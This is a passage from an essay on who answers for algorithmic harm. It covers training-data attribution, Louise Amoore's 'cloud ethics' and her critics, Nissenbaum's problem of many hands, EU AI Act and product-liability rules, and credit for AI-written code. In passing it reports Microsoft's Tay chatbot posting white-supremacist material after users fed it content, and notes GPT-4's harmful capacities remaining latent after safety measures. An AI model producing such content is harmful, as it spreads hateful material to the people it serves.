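A simpler method is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. This needs no retraining, and a close match gives a reader something to inspect. But a match does not show that the document caused the output. If a model writes "grass is green", the search will find many matching documents, and the model would almost certainly have written the same thing without any particular one of them. A search can also miss documents that influenced the output. The network that Google trained on a thousand dead authors might continue a line in Melville's manner without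 using any phrase he wrote, even though it learned that manner from his books. Wührl and colleagues similarly note that string matching may work for some facts but not for style.

How much this matters depends on why somebody wants to know. A student worried about accidental plagiarism needs to find the matching passage and may not care whether it caused the output. A novelist who wants payment might be satisfied by a blanket licence, which doesn't require tracing individual sentences. A blogger building a reputation needs a credit by name. Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single technical solution can serve all these people, and propose that creators, users and intermediary companies negotiate what attribution should do in each setting. Somebody harmed by a risk score would presumably want evidence of cause, which is the hardest kind to get.

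Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which makes part of the tracing easier. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. It can then show its sources alongside the answer, and the operator can record exactly which documents the model received. The operator still cannot tell from that record how much of the answer came from those documents and how much came from the model's weights, which training had already fixed.

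Secrecy is easier to remedy than dispersal. Several non-profit projects have published all the data they trained their language models on, and researchers have built tools for searching collections of that size. With a closed model, outsiders can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data, for example by getting the model to reproduce it, but they cannot search the rest. Wührl and colleagues treat knowing which datasets went into a model as a precondition for tracing any single output. A developer that keeps proper records already knows this and could tell an investigator, much as New York's crime lab could have handed over FST's code five years before a judge made it.

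## Who answers when there is no single author

In her 2021 reply to her reviewers, Amoore called it a fundamental question how a society works out who is responsible for harm. She does not conclude that nobody has to answer for an algorithm, but she thinks an algorithm cannot be accountable in the sense most reformers have in mind, where somebody opens the black box and sees clearly how it reached its decision. People can instead demand a partial account of how it came to be as it is. She admits that this feels like "a kind of heresy". Her publisher's description of the book more conventionally calls cloud ethics "an approach to holding algorithms accountable".

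### Partial accounts

The idea comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people can never fully explain themselves because much of what formed them is beyond their reach. Butler treats this limit as the starting point of ethics. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, published in 2019 as *Doubt and the Algorithm*, Amoore extends the argument to machine learning. She writes that people could not fully explain their decisions before algorithms either. In *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, an episode of The Good Robot podcast, she said that when people reach the limit of holding a technology to account, they should ask what kind of account it gives of itself.

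An algorithm cannot testify, but in Amoore's sense it can give an account of itself, partly through behaviour that its makers did not expect. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting white-supremacist material on Twitter within a day of its release. According to McElroy in Society and Space, Amoore regards such episodes as algorithms giving accounts of themselves, not as lapses from an otherwise rational system. Tay's posts did at least show what the bot would do with whatever its users fed it.

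For her fieldwork, Amoore interviewed designers of neural networks for border control, one of whom said that he "plays with" his models. He trained one on past travel and immigration data and took it to the uniformed border team in the next building, where he compared its scores with the results the team wanted and adjusted it. Amoore also quotes two engineers, Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, on choosing a threshold for such a system. A system that is too sensitive produces more alarms than the staff can handle.

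Suppose 10,000 people cross a border in a day and officers would have good reason to question 10 of them. With the threshold at 0.7, the model flags 8 of the 10 and 192 others. At 0.9, it flags 4 of the 10 and 36 others. A team with time for 40 interviews a day will choose 0.9, so the number of officers on duty determines how suspicious a traveller has to look to be flagged. A partial account of this system could include the thresholds the team tried, the staffing figure and the source of the labels. It would not explain why one traveller scored 0.91, but it could still be very useful to that traveller's lawyer.

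Amoore writes that the answers to such questions are "never authored by a clearly identifiable human" and come from a composite of designers, officers, models and data. Her own example makes this hard to accept fully. No one person wrote the scores, but a particular designer brought the model over and a particular team judged the results, and one of them could have taken responsibility for the threshold.

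She is more convincing about the "human in the loop", the person who approves a system's output before anyone acts on it. This person sees a single number between 0 and 1, without the millions of parameters behind it or the doubts of the people who tuned them, and so has little basis for judging it. Governments still often present this person as an ethical safeguard.

But accountability means both explaining an outcome and bearing the consequences, and Butler's argument is about the first. A driver who does not know why she missed a red light still has to pay for the damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Amoore takes as a model of doubt within science, spoke candidly about his part in building the atomic bomb. But he did so after the war, and his account did not oblige anyone to do anything.

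### Amoore and her critics

Gilbert raised a similar difficulty in the 2021 forum. She thought that Amoore's emphasis on opacity and partiality might "shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms" and keep attention on their design. Her main example was the military. She suggested that armies invest in AI partly because it can exceed what its designers intended. If so, showing that a targeting system is partial and complex gives a general no reason to stop using it.

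Thornton wanted the ethics of these systems tied more firmly to the companies that own and profit from them, and doubted that anyone could resist the sorting of people by attributes while whole industries depend on it. McElroy made a more practical complaint in Society and Space, that the book often reads as "a world apart" from campaigns like the one at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, where tenants organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition in their building.

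Amoore concedes to Thornton in her reply that she does not look mainly to big technology companies for accountability. She thinks the situation is more serious than a few companies' algorithms running public life, because ways of recognising and sorting people spread beyond any one seller. In 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software. Amoore advises responding to such news by asking which other forms of recognition will now grow behind the appearance of accountability.

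Her main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's part in it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Amoore considers the protest necessary, but she argues that by separating war from commerce, it left the science unchallenged. Google and the US Department of Defense also funded Dex-Net, a system for recognising three-dimensional objects, which appears harmless. Amoore concludes that identifying one clear culprit may allow the same form of recognition to spread.

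The example does not quite show this, because work on Dex-Net began before the protest, so the protest cannot have pushed the technique there. It does show that ending one contract does not end a technique. But the employees had not set out to abolish object recognition. They wanted their employer to stop one use of it, and they succeeded because they knew which employer and which contract to object to.

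People ask Amoore about resistance more than any other subject, and she favours strategies that refuse to let a calculation settle somebody's future. She refers readers to her August 2020 article in *The Guardian* about the A-level protests. The pandemic had forced England to cancel exams, and an algorithm had set grades largely from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their students. Students protested until the government withdrew the grades. The case supports Amoore's view, since the objection went beyond bias to the whole practice of inferring a student's future from other people's results. It supports her critics equally well, because the students did not need to know who had written the algorithm, only that the government could withdraw it. The tenants in Brooklyn were in the same position with their landlord.

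### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already considered who is responsible when many people build a computer system. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) uses as a central case the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards found on earlier models, and operators had grown used to dismissing cryptic error messages. This is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and no one seems responsible for the whole.

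Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does. She proposed a standard of care for software producers, including good documentation and independent auditing. She also proposed strict liability for some kinds of software, so that the producer would pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. She wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, because any number of people may have to explain what they did even when a victim needs only one party to pay compensation.

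In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum return to the four barriers and find that machine learning has made them worse. Developers build on other people's data sets, toolkits and trained models, so more people contribute to the final system. A team that reports 95% accuracy can also present the 5% of errors as an unavoidable fact of statistics, even though it chose the data and decided when the model was good enough.

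Amoore could accept most of this diagnosis. She and Nissenbaum differ over what to do when nobody can give a full explanation. Amoore looks for more places where people can challenge the algorithm, while Nissenbaum wants to settle in advance who owes what. Their approaches are compatible, though only Nissenbaum's gives an injured person someone to claim from. The border team's record of rejected thresholds would help with both.

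### How European law names somebody

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". A company can therefore be the provider of a system without having written any of its code. The high-risk uses include several that concern Amoore, such as assessing the risk a traveller poses at a border.

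The role of provider can also pass to another party, and deciding who holds it does not require tracing a weight to its source. If an agency buys a risk-scoring system and retrains it in a way that the seller had not planned for and that affects its compliance with the Act, this "substantial modification" makes the agency the provider of the modified system. The seller must still cooperate and supply information. A reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system normally becomes its provider too. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the original provider specified and assessed at the outset do not count as substantial modifications, so that provider remains responsible.

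The Act even offers something like a partial account. People seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But police and border authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public, which supports Amoore's doubts about registers. The timetable has also been contentious. The Act set August 2026 for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control.

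Compensation comes under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. The preamble excludes "the mere source code of software", which it classes as information. The drafters had different reasons from Amoore's, but they too distinguished a working system from its code.

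A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that the defect or the causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the manufacturer may try to rebut. So the difficulty of tracing an output to its origins, which Amoore sees as an obstacle to finding a responsible author, can help a claimant in court. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

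The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A traveller whom officers turned away because of a risk score gets nothing from it. Many of the harms in *Cloud Ethics* also fall outside it, so having a liable manufacturer would not help the people who suffered them.

Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, has a more basic objection to regulation. An older credit program might follow a rule that anybody with an income below X and savings below Y is high-risk, and legislators could argue about X and Y. Deep learning finds its own features in the data and generates new thresholds of what is good or normal. Amoore thinks that regulators who try to bring it under "good governance" are appealing to a different order of knowledge. This is a serious problem for laws about how a model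 should classify people, but much less so for laws that require a company to keep records or pay damages. One of her main examples, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, profiled voters with methods that few outsiders understood, but the company was easy to identify.

### Generative models

Amoore has since extended her argument to generative AI. In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) contrast generative models with older systems that learned to match inputs to labels. A generative model estimates the distribution its training data came from, then draws new examples from that estimate. It may produce a face that falls between the faces in its training set and matches none of them. Amoore and her colleagues argue that a racist or sexist output therefore "may never be traceable".

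This goes further than the chapter, in which Amoore asked critics to locate the dispersed acts of writing behind an algorithm. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new output can still have measurable causes. In the one-weight police model, the final score did not appear in any record either, but retraining without the southern records showed how much they had raised it. Measuring such causes is far harder in a large model.

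Legal challenges have led governments to remove nationality from the data that some algorithms receive, but Amoore and colleagues argue that a generative model may use the category anyway. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the words "Marie Curie was", and it supplied her nationality. This fact was almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, but nobody had to enter nationality as a separate field for the model to use it. Filters on outputs have a similar limit. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the capacity to generate harmful content "remain[s] latent" after its safety measures.

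Amoore and colleagues return to the question of forks with a military example. In a demonstration by the software company Palantir, an operator asks a language model for three courses of action against enemy equipment, and it suggests an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team. The researchers ask what the model would have had to learn from to propose de-escalation. That is a good question, but the operator had asked for ways to "target" the equipment, which is part of the answer. Someone at Palantir presumably wrote that scene and could explain the choice.

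### When a model writes the source code

Amoore's chapter is about everything in an algorithm that exceeds its source code. By 2026, the authorship of the source code had become complicated too. At Anthropic, for example, the company's model Claude now writes most of the code. When a programmer runs Git's "blame" command on such code, it may return the name of a coding agent, a program that does software tasks largely by itself.

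An expert reading the code could still find a function like the one in New York's DNA program, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Finding out why it was there would be harder if an agent wrote it, because no lawyer can question an agent under oath about why it chose a 97% threshold. The expert would need the instructions somebody gave the agent and a record of who checked the result.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) looked for that record. They read the documentation for four coding tools, together with eighteen policy documents from seven companies, and compared them at each step from assigning a task to deploying the code. The software platforms control what an agent may do and the contracts determine who answers for the output, but neither refers to the other.

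The terms of Cursor, one of the four tools, make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. But Cursor also offers a product that does this evaluation, using criteria the user sets once, and records the result as an approval. The approval looks the same whether a person or the product did the evaluation. GitHub's agent, by contrast, cannot approve or merge its own changes. GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate what its AI features produce. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the documents for large customers that they searched, though other law might still impose one.

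Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation showing that a user had done the checking the terms require. Approvals were weak evidence of checking even before agents arrived. In a study they cite of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% concerned defects. They also borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. Their study is about published documents, so it cannot show how carefully programmers check code in practice. But it does expose a weakness in the case for assigned duties, because a contract can name a responsible person without giving that person any real control. Amoore feared the same about the human in the loop. The EU's product liability rules are less exposed to this problem, because a company that sells finished software is its manufacturer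 whatever tool wrote the code.

Mathematicians have been arguing about credit for AI's work, and some now disclose in their papers what AI contributed. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Credit and responsibility are easier to separate in mathematics than in policing. When a computer has checked a proof, readers can trust it without anyone's name, so the name mainly records who or what did the work. Nobody can check a risk score like this, and the person it describes needs somebody who can correct the score and pay for the harm. OpenAI's signature at least identifies an organisation that could do both. Claude's name may record a proof's origin more accurately, but a reader would still have to take a complaint about the paper to Anthropic.
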